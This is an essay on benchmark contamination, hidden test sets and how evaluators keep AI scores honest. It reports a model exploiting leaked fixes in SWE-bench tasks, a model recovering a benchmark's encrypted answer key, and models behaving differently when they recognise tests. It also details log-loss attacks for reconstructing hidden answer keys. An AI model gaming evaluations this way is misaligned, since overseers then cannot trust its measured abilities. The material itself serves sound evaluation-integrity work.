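With 500 items in each set and scores around 70 percent, the standard error of the gap between public and hidden scores is 2.9 percentage points. A gap smaller than about 5.7 points could easily be chance. For an evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability would take about 3,700 items in each set.

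Rewording the public items takes less work than writing new ones. It also makes the score gap less noisy, because a model usually gets both versions of a question right or both wrong. If its results differ on 10 percent of 500 such pairs, the standard error of the gap is only about 1.4 points. But a reworded item is still close to the original, so a model that has memorised the original may answer it from memory.

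### When the hidden set is harder

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They concluded that this was probably because the new photographs were slightly harder, rather than because programs had been tuned to the old ones for years. Tuning should have made the newest programs lose the most, but the ranking hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues instead selected the photographs whose labels people agreed on most, the drop disappeared.

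Rewording can also change a test's difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and reworded items from four public tests. In one of them, HellaSwag, a model has to choose the right ending for a short passage. Models that nobody had deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because the rewording had made the questions harder. The gap was just as large for models deliberately trained on test items.

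Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the gap of a baseline model, Llama 2, from every other model's gap. This removes the effect of the change in difficulty, but also that of any contamination the other models share with Llama 2. They call Llama 2 clean, although it came out four years after HellaSwag and could have trained on it. The subtraction shows only which models gained more than Llama 2 did.

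Difficulty is also the main problem in interpreting Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 23.3 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the commercial ones from start-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6 and 9.1 percent. Scale AI later published new runs on the public tasks with no cost limit and up to 250 steps per task, and Claude Sonnet 4's public score rose to 42.7 percent. Its commercial score is still listed as 9.1 percent. Subtracting one leaderboard's score from the other's now gives a gap of 34 points instead of the original 8.5, mostly because the set-up changed.

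Newer models allow a fairer comparison. Scale AI ran these four with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied their scores from both of Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026. The margins for the gaps follow from the published margins for each score.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Gap in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
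| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | ±6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | ±7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | ±7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | ±7.1 |

Three of the gaps are too large to be chance, but nobody has shown that start-ups' code is as easy to work on as the open-source projects in the public set. The differences between models are more informative, because all four faced the same tasks. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that its score on the public tasks overstates its ability. The evidence is weak because that difference has a margin of error of around 10 points and is the largest of the six possible comparisons among these models. GPT-5.4 may also be worse at the kinds of software that start-ups write.

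Models may also have found answers during the test. Morph cites a user's report that the public tasks came with each project's full history, including the fix the model was supposed to write. In a trial with mini-swe-agent, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 percent of 100 tasks. The harness's developers closed the report a few days later, but it is unclear whether Scale AI's runs were affected or whether the commercial tasks had the same flaw.

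Scale AI's held-out tasks would be a better comparison set than the commercial ones, because they mirror the public tasks but come from other projects. For a model that solves about half the tasks, comparing the held-out and public sets would reliably detect a gap of about 7 points. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, results on the held-out tasks will not appear on the public leaderboards. Those results would be useful because OpenAI reports that the best models' score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the held-out tasks could show how much of that improvement carries over to unfamiliar projects.

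A score gap is stronger evidence that developers tuned their agents to familiar material if the unfamiliar items are easier. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent tasks from projects that the older SWE-bench test had used and from projects it had not. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96 percent of the first group and 18.89 percent of the second, even though the projects in the second group were generally smaller and simpler. This fits with developers having tuned their agents to the familiar projects. However, the first group has only about 200 tasks, so the margin of error on the 4-point gap is about 6 points.

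### When the format is different

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, use a program to turn new research papers into test items every six months, so they don't have to write a twin by hand. In their benchmark, ArxivRollBench, the model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. After each round, Liang and colleagues publish the items and stop using them as a private test.

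They compare a model's score on these private items with its score on public tests in the same field, such as mathematics. For one pair of tests, with a public score $P$ and a private score $C$, their "rugged score" is

$$2\,\frac{P - C}{P + C},$$

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. (The full version averages this over all pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner.) The models' results ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the Phi and Qwen families highest, and Liang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that public tests overestimate the model.

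This is hard to accept because the public and private tests use different tasks. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of a public set of science questions correctly and puts 30 percent of the private test's shuffled passages in the right order. Its rugged score is 0.86 even if it has never seen an item from either test. The private test may also be harder.

Some of the low private scores don't seem to measure ability. The ordering task offers four choices, so random guessing should score about 25 percent. Phi-3-Mini scored between 3 and 7 percent in all eight fields. Qwen3-14B scored about 5 percent, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30. Models that do so much worse than guessing are probably not giving answers that the scoring program recognises. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, and a model that reasons at length before it answers would often run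 out of space. Such failures lower the private score and so raise the rugged score.

The retired sets could provide a much better comparison. The retired and new items come from the same program, so their format is identical and their difficulty should be similar. If a model released next year does much better on the retired items than on the new ones, contamination will be a plausible explanation.

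Even a perfectly matched hidden test can fail to reveal that a model was trained on imitations of the public test, because that training may raise both scores equally. An evaluator could check for this by adding a third test of the same skill in a new format. A drop from the public test to the hidden one would then suggest that the model memorised items. A further drop on the third test would suggest either that the model was tuned to the format or that the new format is harder. Comparing several models would help separate these two explanations, because a harder format should lower all their scores.

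### How much memorising can add

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of contamination by training small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

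With up to ten copies of the test problems in their training data, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, the scores fell to nearly zero, so almost all of a contaminated model's score was inflation.

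The size of the gap also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. One wrong word can derail a recited solution, and this is more likely in long solutions. An evaluator testing the same model on the same items could therefore find a large gap at temperature 0 and hardly any at temperature 1.

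These results don't show how inflated the scores of leading models are. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2 percent of the training text, while an accidental leak into the trillions of words used to train a commercial model would be a far smaller share. But commercial models are much larger, and the larger models in the experiment memorised more easily. The small models also had nearly 100 points to gain, because they couldn't solve the problems without memorising them, while a model that can already solve 90 percent of a test can gain at most 10.

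### When there is no gap

A gap close to zero is useful if the evaluator also reports how large a gap the comparison could have detected. Xiao and Cheng do this for 47 public models, including Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Most of the 47 are now at least two years old. The smallest gap their comparison can reliably detect is between 3.4 and 5 points, depending on the test. After they subtracted the baseline, the typical gap was zero and 95 percent of the gaps were 3.5 points or less. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

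The 47 models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded items as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997. The method can detect cheating, since a deliberately contaminated model that Xiao and Cheng added to the GSM8K ranking fell 17 places on the reworded items. Their conclusion that contamination rarely reordered these models is therefore well supported. But they go too far in attributing the small gaps to an absence of contamination, because the method could miss inflation of 2 or 3 points in a single model, or any inflation shared with Llama 2.

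A zero gap also means little if the hidden items have leaked. In Xiao and Cheng, models trained on the reworded test scored about 9 points worse on the originals than on the reworded items, after the baseline correction. The usual comparison flagged none of these models. The problem showed up only with a third set, made up of newly written items, which produced a gap of 33 points.

A zero gap also can't prove that a model never saw the public test. In an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, training on a single copy of MATH made most models much better at predicting the published solutions word by word, yet their scores stayed close to zero. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust the public score, because the model gained nothing from the leak, but it matters more to someone checking whether a developer kept a promise not to train on the test.

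## How hidden test content leaks, and how it is replaced

A gap between public and hidden scores is informative only while the hidden items stay secret, and an evaluator often can't tell whether they have leaked. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and a developer whose model does well on a leaked test has little reason to report the leak. Items can leak through the people who keep them, the candidates who see them, the servers that process them, the scores that evaluators release, and the tested model itself.

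### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

The PCAOB doesn't tell an audit firm in advance how it chooses audits for inspection, and it keeps the chosen audits secret until it notifies the firm. KPMG obtained both kinds of information, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts the firm admitted. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013, and the firm made improving its results a priority. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG. He brought the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus of each inspection and the selection criteria.

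The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits on it, and apparently nobody changed any of the papers. The list mainly helped partners prepare for the inspectors' questions. The selection criteria stayed useful for longer, and KPMG gave them to a consultant it had hired to predict the next year's inspections.

In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. This time the leak came early enough for KPMG to change its audit files, because auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final file, and these files were still open. Senior staff reviewed the papers of seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. They told others at the firm that this was routine work on all 35 banks in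 a monitoring programme. That year the inspectors had no comments on KPMG's audits of the banks' general allowances for bad loans, although they had often criticised this work before.

After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten replacement banks and found deficiencies in KPMG's auditing of loan allowances at six. The contrast with the original inspections may partly reflect the change of banks or stricter reading by inspectors after the scandal, but it suggests that the original inspections would have badly misled the PCAOB about KPMG's work.

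The scheme ended in 2017, when Sweet warned a partner about an upcoming inspection and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. KPMG paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

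Encryption would not have prevented these leaks, because Sweet and Wada had access to the information through their jobs. KPMG has since shortened its deadline for locking audit files from 45 days to two business days, which makes a stolen list less useful. But the shorter deadline would have made little difference in 2017, when Wada passed on a list of 47 audits still under way. An inspector can avoid this problem by choosing the audits only after the firm has locked the files, so there is no list to steal beforehand.

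### Questions that candidates remember

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. In 1993 it introduced an adaptive computer version, in which software chooses each question based on the candidate's performance so far. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that ETS offered this version almost every day and the paper version four times a year, with new questions for each paper sitting. Candidates could take the computer test on different days because, in theory, no two would get the same questions.

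ETS used one pool of questions continuously for almost a year. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the computer test in the second half of 1994. They memorised what they saw, and by December Kaplan had a list of about 200 current questions, which it sent to ETS. Motz (1997), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, notes in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* that ETS had assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools at once, which Kaplan's findings contradicted.

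ETS at first thanked Kaplan, then sued it for copying the questions. Kaplan's motives were disputed. Motz thought a jury could find that the company had wanted to discredit the computer test and so gain time to develop courses for it. In a 1998 settlement, Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

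A lawsuit can stop a company, but it is less useful against thousands of candidates who talk to their friends. Even a few of them can probably do damage. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised tests, reports that ETS's president, Nancy Cole, admitted in testimony that one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

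### Prompts on the developer's servers

A developer can read every prompt that evaluators send to its servers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much test material researchers sent to OpenAI in the first year of ChatGPT. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 used ChatGPT's web interface, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. The count excludes items sent through the API, because OpenAI's policy was not to train on those.

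These figures don't show that OpenAI trained on the items. They are also partly estimates, since Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset if it didn't mention taking a sample. Most of the datasets were probably available online anyway. But the study does show how careless researchers can be. Fewer used the web version of ChatGPT after OpenAI released the API in March 2023, but some continued until at least September, often because it was free. Some also typed in the correct answers, either as examples or so that ChatGPT could use them for grading.

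A developer that wants to exclude leaked test items from training may have trouble finding them. Researchers usually add their own instructions to an item and sometimes reword it to see whether the model can still handle it. A search for exact copies would miss the reworded items.

The test may also reach companies other than the tested model's developer. Evaluators often use a second model to grade free-text answers, and the company that runs the grader then receives both the questions and the answer key. *QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, therefore requires its users to run the grader on their own machines or through an API that guarantees not to train on the inputs. Its software also keeps the correct answers encrypted on disk. Evaluators who use an outside grader still have to trust a company's promise. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed private benchmarking as an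 alternative to trusting model owners in this way, and secure enclaves are one way to do it.

### Answers inferred from scores

Contestants can work out a hidden answer key by changing one answer at a time, but they can do it much faster under some scoring rules, such as log loss, which many contests use. Under log loss, the contestant gives a probability for each possible answer, and the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

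Suppose a hidden test has two pictures, each of a cat, a dog or a bird. For the first picture, the contestant enters probabilities of 13.5, 36.8 and 49.7 percent for the three animals in that order, so the penalty is 2, 1 or 0.70, depending on which is correct. For the second, it enters 0.03, 1.8 and 98.1 percent, with penalties of 8, 4 or 0.02. The score depends on the correct answers as follows.

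| | Second is a cat | Second is a dog | Second is a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is a cat | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First is a dog | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First is a bird | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores are different. If the contest reports 3.00, the contestant knows that the first picture is a cat and the second a dog, without having a program that can tell cats from dogs.

These probabilities come from *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017). Whitehill used the same method in a real contest, where contestants had to predict the best cervical cancer treatment from medical images. There were 512 test images, each with three possible answers, and he worked out the answers for up to six images with each submission. After 98 rounds he had all 512 and was fourth of 848 on the leaderboard with a perfect score. The contest allowed five submissions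 a day, so the limit would have delayed him by less than three weeks.

The final ranking also counted images whose scores nobody had seen, and Whitehill fell to 225th. He still finished ahead of almost three quarters of the entrants, although he knew only a quarter of the answers and had entered equal probabilities for the rest.

Contestants can also benefit from repeated scores without working out any of the hidden answers. ImageNet's organisers allowed two submissions a week to their test server. In a notice to contestants, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, about four times what one account would have allowed. With the extra scores, the team could pick the best of many similar programs and decide what to try next. The organisers asked the team to stay out of the competition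 for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake.

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by letting members of the public enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to Llama 4's release. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the Arena about its own treatment.

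### What the tested model gives away

Researchers like to publish a model's full answers so that others can check the scoring. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes how this can leak a test even if the researchers are careful. Its researchers used a gated test, whose owners restrict access to the questions, and stored only a fingerprint of each prompt. When they checked their data before publication, they still found 198 files with a total of 5,669 matches to the test questions, because the model had restated the questions in its reasoning. They decided to publish the derived results openly and to put the raw answers under the same restrictions as the test.

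Evaluators can show outsiders what a test looks like without putting the live items on the internet. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, describes a plan to publish ten to twenty sample grammar items per language, all written for the test but never used in it. The live items still reach a company's servers when a model hosted there is tested.

A model may also recognise a test from its form without having seen the items. Ordinary users seldom ask for a single letter from A to D, or describe an invented company in which every email concerns one ethical dilemma. A model that notices such signs may behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Secrecy does little to prevent this, so the evaluator has to make the test resemble normal use. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model identified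 a benchmark during testing and recovered its protected answers.

### Fewer submissions and coarser scores

An evaluator can limit what its scores reveal by releasing fewer of them or making them less precise. A score with $s$ possible values reveals at most $\log_2 s$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The key to Whitehill's 512 three-way questions contains about 811 bits. If the contest had rounded its scores to whole percentages, with 101 possible values, nobody could have recovered the complete key in fewer than 122 submissions. Scores in steps of 10 percent would have raised that minimum to 235, and pass-or-fail results would have raised it to 812. Rounding only slows the leak, so it works best with a firm limit on submissions.

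Limiting feedback this way also makes the score less useful to honest contestants. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) instead proposes a leaderboard that publishes a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again.

They tested the Ladder rule against a simple attack. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 400 sheets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent (about half), and combines them into one sheet by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will get about 57 percent of the leaderboard's questions right, but only 50 percent of new ones. Under the Ladder rule, random sheets soon stop setting new records, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the remaining submissions.

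The rule seems to do little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest under the rule, the ranking hardly changed. But that contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay couldn't show how much the rule reduces overfitting.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the Ladder fails if a contestant can open a new account for every submission, because each account starts without a previous best. Baidu's 30 accounts suggest this is a realistic worry. The same paper calculates that the test would need a million items to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, although the Ladder may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) adds randomness to the published scores so an attacker can't exploit tiny differences.

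AI evaluators rarely have more than a few thousand items, so limiting the number of runs probably matters more than the exact rule for publishing scores. ARC Prize applies a simple limit by running each semi-private test once. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena let each company test at most about three private versions at a time and publish every score permanently. A company could still test many versions over a year, but readers could see how many attempts its best score had taken.

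### Rotating items and capping exposure

After Kaplan's visit, ETS began to rotate its pools of questions. A test maker can also cap how often the software shows each question. Adaptive tests need such a cap because the software picks the question that reveals most about a candidate of a given ability, so it tends to reuse the same questions. With a cap, it sometimes has to use a less informative question, which makes the test slightly less precise.

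A cap requires a large pool. If each candidate answers 30 questions and the software may show each question to at most 10 percent of candidates, the pool needs at least 300 questions. Suppose 15 people with perfect memories take this test. The chance that at least one of them sees a given question is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{15} \approx 0.79,$$

so the next candidate could know 79 percent of the questions in advance. With a pool of 1,500 questions and an exposure of 2 percent, the figure falls to 26 percent. The test maker has to write five times as many questions and still hasn't stopped the leak.

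Cole told the Los Angeles Times in 1994, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions." Test makers later said they had moved to much larger question pools and changed them more often, but FairTest objects in *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* that there is no proof of this.

AI evaluators could limit exposure by sending each model only part of the test. If each run used a random 200 of 2,000 items, a developer would have received about 65 percent of the items after ten runs, whereas a full test would reveal all of them in the first run. But for a model that gets 70 percent right, the standard error of the score would rise from 1 percentage point to about 3.2.

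Reusing old test items after a break is less useful against AI developers than against students. Most students who memorised last year's questions are no longer taking the test, but a developer that keeps its logs can still train on the questions years later. An AI evaluator that suspects a leak should therefore retire the items permanently.

### A published test with a known ceiling

*CapBencher* (2026) instead proposes publishing the questions but making part of the answer random. The test's creators rewrite each question so that it has several equally correct answers, then publish one of these, chosen at random, as the solution. For example, a question might ask for a number that is one more or one less than 3 times 6. Both 17 and 19 are correct, and a coin flip decides which one is published as the solution.

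A model that solves every question has an expected score of 50 percent, because it will match the published answer only half the time. On a test with 1,000 questions, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 55 percent by luck. If a model scores 70 percent, it has almost certainly had access to the published answers, for example through its training data. The evaluator can detect this without seeing the weights or the training data. A model that has not had access to the published answers and can solve 60 percent of the questions should score about 30 percent, so models still rank in the same order on average, but the differences between them are half as large.

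The ceiling is a less reliable alarm for weak models. Suppose a model that can solve 60 percent of the questions has also memorised the published answers to a fifth of them. It will score

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44,$$

or 44 percent, well above the 30 percent it deserves but below the ceiling. It would have to memorise about 29 percent of the answers before its expected score passed 50 percent.

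A developer could also have a stronger model solve the published questions and train its own model on those solutions. This would raise the score towards the ceiling but not above it, because the stronger model has no information about which answers the coin flips selected. *CapBencher* is therefore better at detecting leaked answers than at detecting practice on the questions. It also needs questions with several equally correct answers, which are easy to write for arithmetic but probably harder for essay writing or software repair.

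### Fresh and generated items

If evaluators can't keep old items secret, they can write new ones faster than developers can train on them. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training ended. LiveBench covers more subjects and regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles.

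Neither test depends on keeping its questions secret for years, so outsiders can inspect the older ones. But dates protect a test only if developers report training cutoffs correctly, and a company may keep training a model after its stated cutoff. A new contest problem may also be a variant of an old one.

Using only the newest problems can leave an evaluator with very few. Suppose a source supplies 40 suitable problems a month and a model's training ended three months ago. The evaluator has 120 problems, so a score of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. Waiting another year would raise the total to 600, but by then people would probably care about a newer model.

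Chatbot Arena gets fresh items from its users, who enter their own prompts. Companies can still learn what kinds of prompts to expect. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's prompts, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The improvement may be partly real, since the prompts come from actual users, but it shows how much a developer can gain from knowing the type of question.

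Generating new items with a program takes much less work than writing them by hand. A program can replace the numbers in a word problem, build a new maze or shuffle the sentences of a new research paper, as Liang and colleagues do. Such items work well against plain memorisation, as they did with the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, but less well against a developer that has figured out how the program makes them and can generate millions for practice.

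Programs are also limited in what they can write. An opinion article in Education Week (1995) said that computer-generated questions seemed feasible in mathematics but not in verbal subjects. Language models can now write verbal questions too, but someone still has to check that each has one correct answer and isn't much easier than intended. New items are still expensive for hand-built tasks like the games in ARC-AGI-3.

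Replacing test items makes scores harder to compare over time, even when new items are cheap to produce. Suppose one model scores 70 percent on the January edition of a test and a newer one scores 66 percent on the July edition. If the July questions are hard enough to lower scores by 6 points, the newer model is better. The evaluator can check by running the January model on the July questions, if the company still offers that model. It would have to do this for every older model it wants to keep in the ranking, and pay for each run.

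Exam boards often solve this problem by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in every edition. Because the anchors don't change, differences in candidates' scores on them reflect ability and not the difficulty of the edition. With 50 anchors, however, a model's anchor score has a standard error of more than 6 points, which is too imprecise to compare models with similar scores. With 500 the error falls to about 2 points, but the evaluator must then reuse 500 questions in every edition and keep them secret from developers for years.

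## The case against secret tests

An evaluator that keeps hundreds of questions secret for years asks everyone else to trust that the questions are good and the scoring is fair. The argument for secrecy has three premises: developers will game a test if they can see it, gaming destroys the test as a measurement, and secrecy prevents gaming with acceptable drawbacks. For AI tests, the claims about gaming are fairly easy to defend, but it is much harder to show that the drawbacks of secrecy are acceptable.

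### Does disclosure lead to gaming?

Police forces, tax authorities and credit bureaus have all defended secrecy by arguing that people would game their methods if they knew them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that this is true much less often than institutions claim. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under four conditions:

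- The measure is weak, meaning that it is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about.
- People can change the features that the decision-maker discloses.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves people's results without making them any more deserving.

In one of their examples, a software company screens job applicants by checking whether they subscribe to computer magazines. This meets all four conditions, because anyone can buy a subscription without becoming a better programmer. If the company used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could safely disclose this, since the practical way to get better grades is to study. Gaming is also hard when an algorithm combines many features in a complicated way, because people would have to know how it combines them and then change several at once.

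Published AI tests, however, meet all four conditions. A few hundred questions cover only a small sample of what the evaluator wants to measure. The developer decides what goes into the model's training data, and adding the questions and answers takes almost no effort. Memorizing the answers doesn't make the model more capable. Cofone and Strandburg mostly have in mind individuals who can't easily work out which changes would help them, whereas a developer can run a published test as often as it likes and see what raises the score. They also accept that people can easily avoid a few known enforcement sites, such as drink-driving checkpoints.

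The four conditions also show how much an evaluator can safely publish. Suppose it discloses that its test covers research-level number theory, and who wrote and funded the problems. A developer could respond mainly by making its model better at number theory, which is a real improvement. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to hide the test items and any upcoming selection, but not the test's purpose, origin or funding.

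Cofone and Strandburg add that institutions have self-interested reasons for secrecy. A weak measure is easy to game, so its owner can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide how weak it is. They recommend looking for a stronger measure instead. Mathematics has an unusually good one in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which collects unsolved problems and uses programs to check proposed solutions. A model can't memorise a solution that nobody has found. But this works only where a program can recognise a correct answer that no person knows, and each solved problem leaves one fewer to test later models.

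### Does gaming destroy the measurement?

A test can remain useful despite a good deal of gaming if its users only want to know which model is better. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 models ranked in almost the same order on reworded questions as on the public originals. Some strategic behaviour is even welcome. Cofone and Strandburg describe a borrower who learns that lenders value prompt repayment, starts paying her debts on time, and so becomes a better credit risk.

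Rankings are not enough for a safety evaluator, who has to decide whether a model meets a fixed standard. Suppose a model must refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests, and every developer inflates its score by 10 points. The ranking stays the same, but a model that really refuses only 85 percent passes. Rankings also stay accurate only if developers game the test to a similar extent, which nobody can count on.

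Contamination can make a test score almost meaningless. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems but none out of ten recent ones, all among the easiest on Codeforces, a programming contest site. The samples were small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Faulty questions that outsiders cannot see

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI has published only 12 of them. In June 2026 it released a corrected version. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

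Epoch AI had not expected nearly so many errors. Its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, mentions known uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumes a rate of 10 percent to be conservative.

Wrong answers in a key make models look worse than they are. If the key is wrong for 20 of 100 hidden problems, a perfect model will score 80 percent, and readers will conclude that it can't solve a fifth of the problems. It is unclear how many of FrontierMath's errors lowered scores in this way. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, the correction generally raised scores but left the rankings broadly intact.

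A hidden problem can also be easier than its author thinks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. If the problem had been public, a specialist who knew the preprint might have pointed out the shortcut earlier.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the questions, and few people could check research-level mathematics in their spare time. Epoch AI deserves credit for reporting the errors and keeping the old version available for comparison, but outsiders learned how common the errors were only because Epoch AI chose to tell them. A curator with more to lose might have corrected the errors quietly or left them in place.

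### OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2 percent. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see much of it. Epoch AI had not mentioned this when it introduced FrontierMath in November, apparently because its contract with OpenAI forbade it.

Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a forum post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted mistakes and wrote, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent."

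OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader pointed out that breaking a written, legally binding promise would be a bigger legal risk, for example if a whistleblower came forward. OpenAI staff have said that they did not use the problems to guide the development of o3, but outsiders can't check this claim. Even without training on the problems, a company can use them to choose between versions of a model or to find which areas of mathematics need more work. Competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath, because OpenAI's access was exclusive.

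Epoch AI's main safeguard is a holdout set. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and has the statements and solutions for all but a 50-question holdout. The holdout was still incomplete in January 2025, so it offered little protection when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, and withheld some of those from OpenAI too. The table shows OpenAI's access when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, before the June 2026 correction, and excludes the 12 public problems.

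| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could read | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on problems not held out | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could read even the held-out problems and lacked only the solutions, many of which a company that employs mathematicians could work out. The Tier 4 holdout is better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* confirms that OpenAI had neither the 20 held-out problems nor their solutions.

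Epoch AI reports no statistically significant difference, in either Tiers 1–3 or Tier 4, between GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems OpenAI had seen and problems it hadn't. In Tier 4 the model did better on the unseen problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. But the holdouts are small. In Tiers 1–3, with 237 seen problems and 53 unseen ones, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more. It might expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but it would probably miss an advantage of 5 or 10 points.

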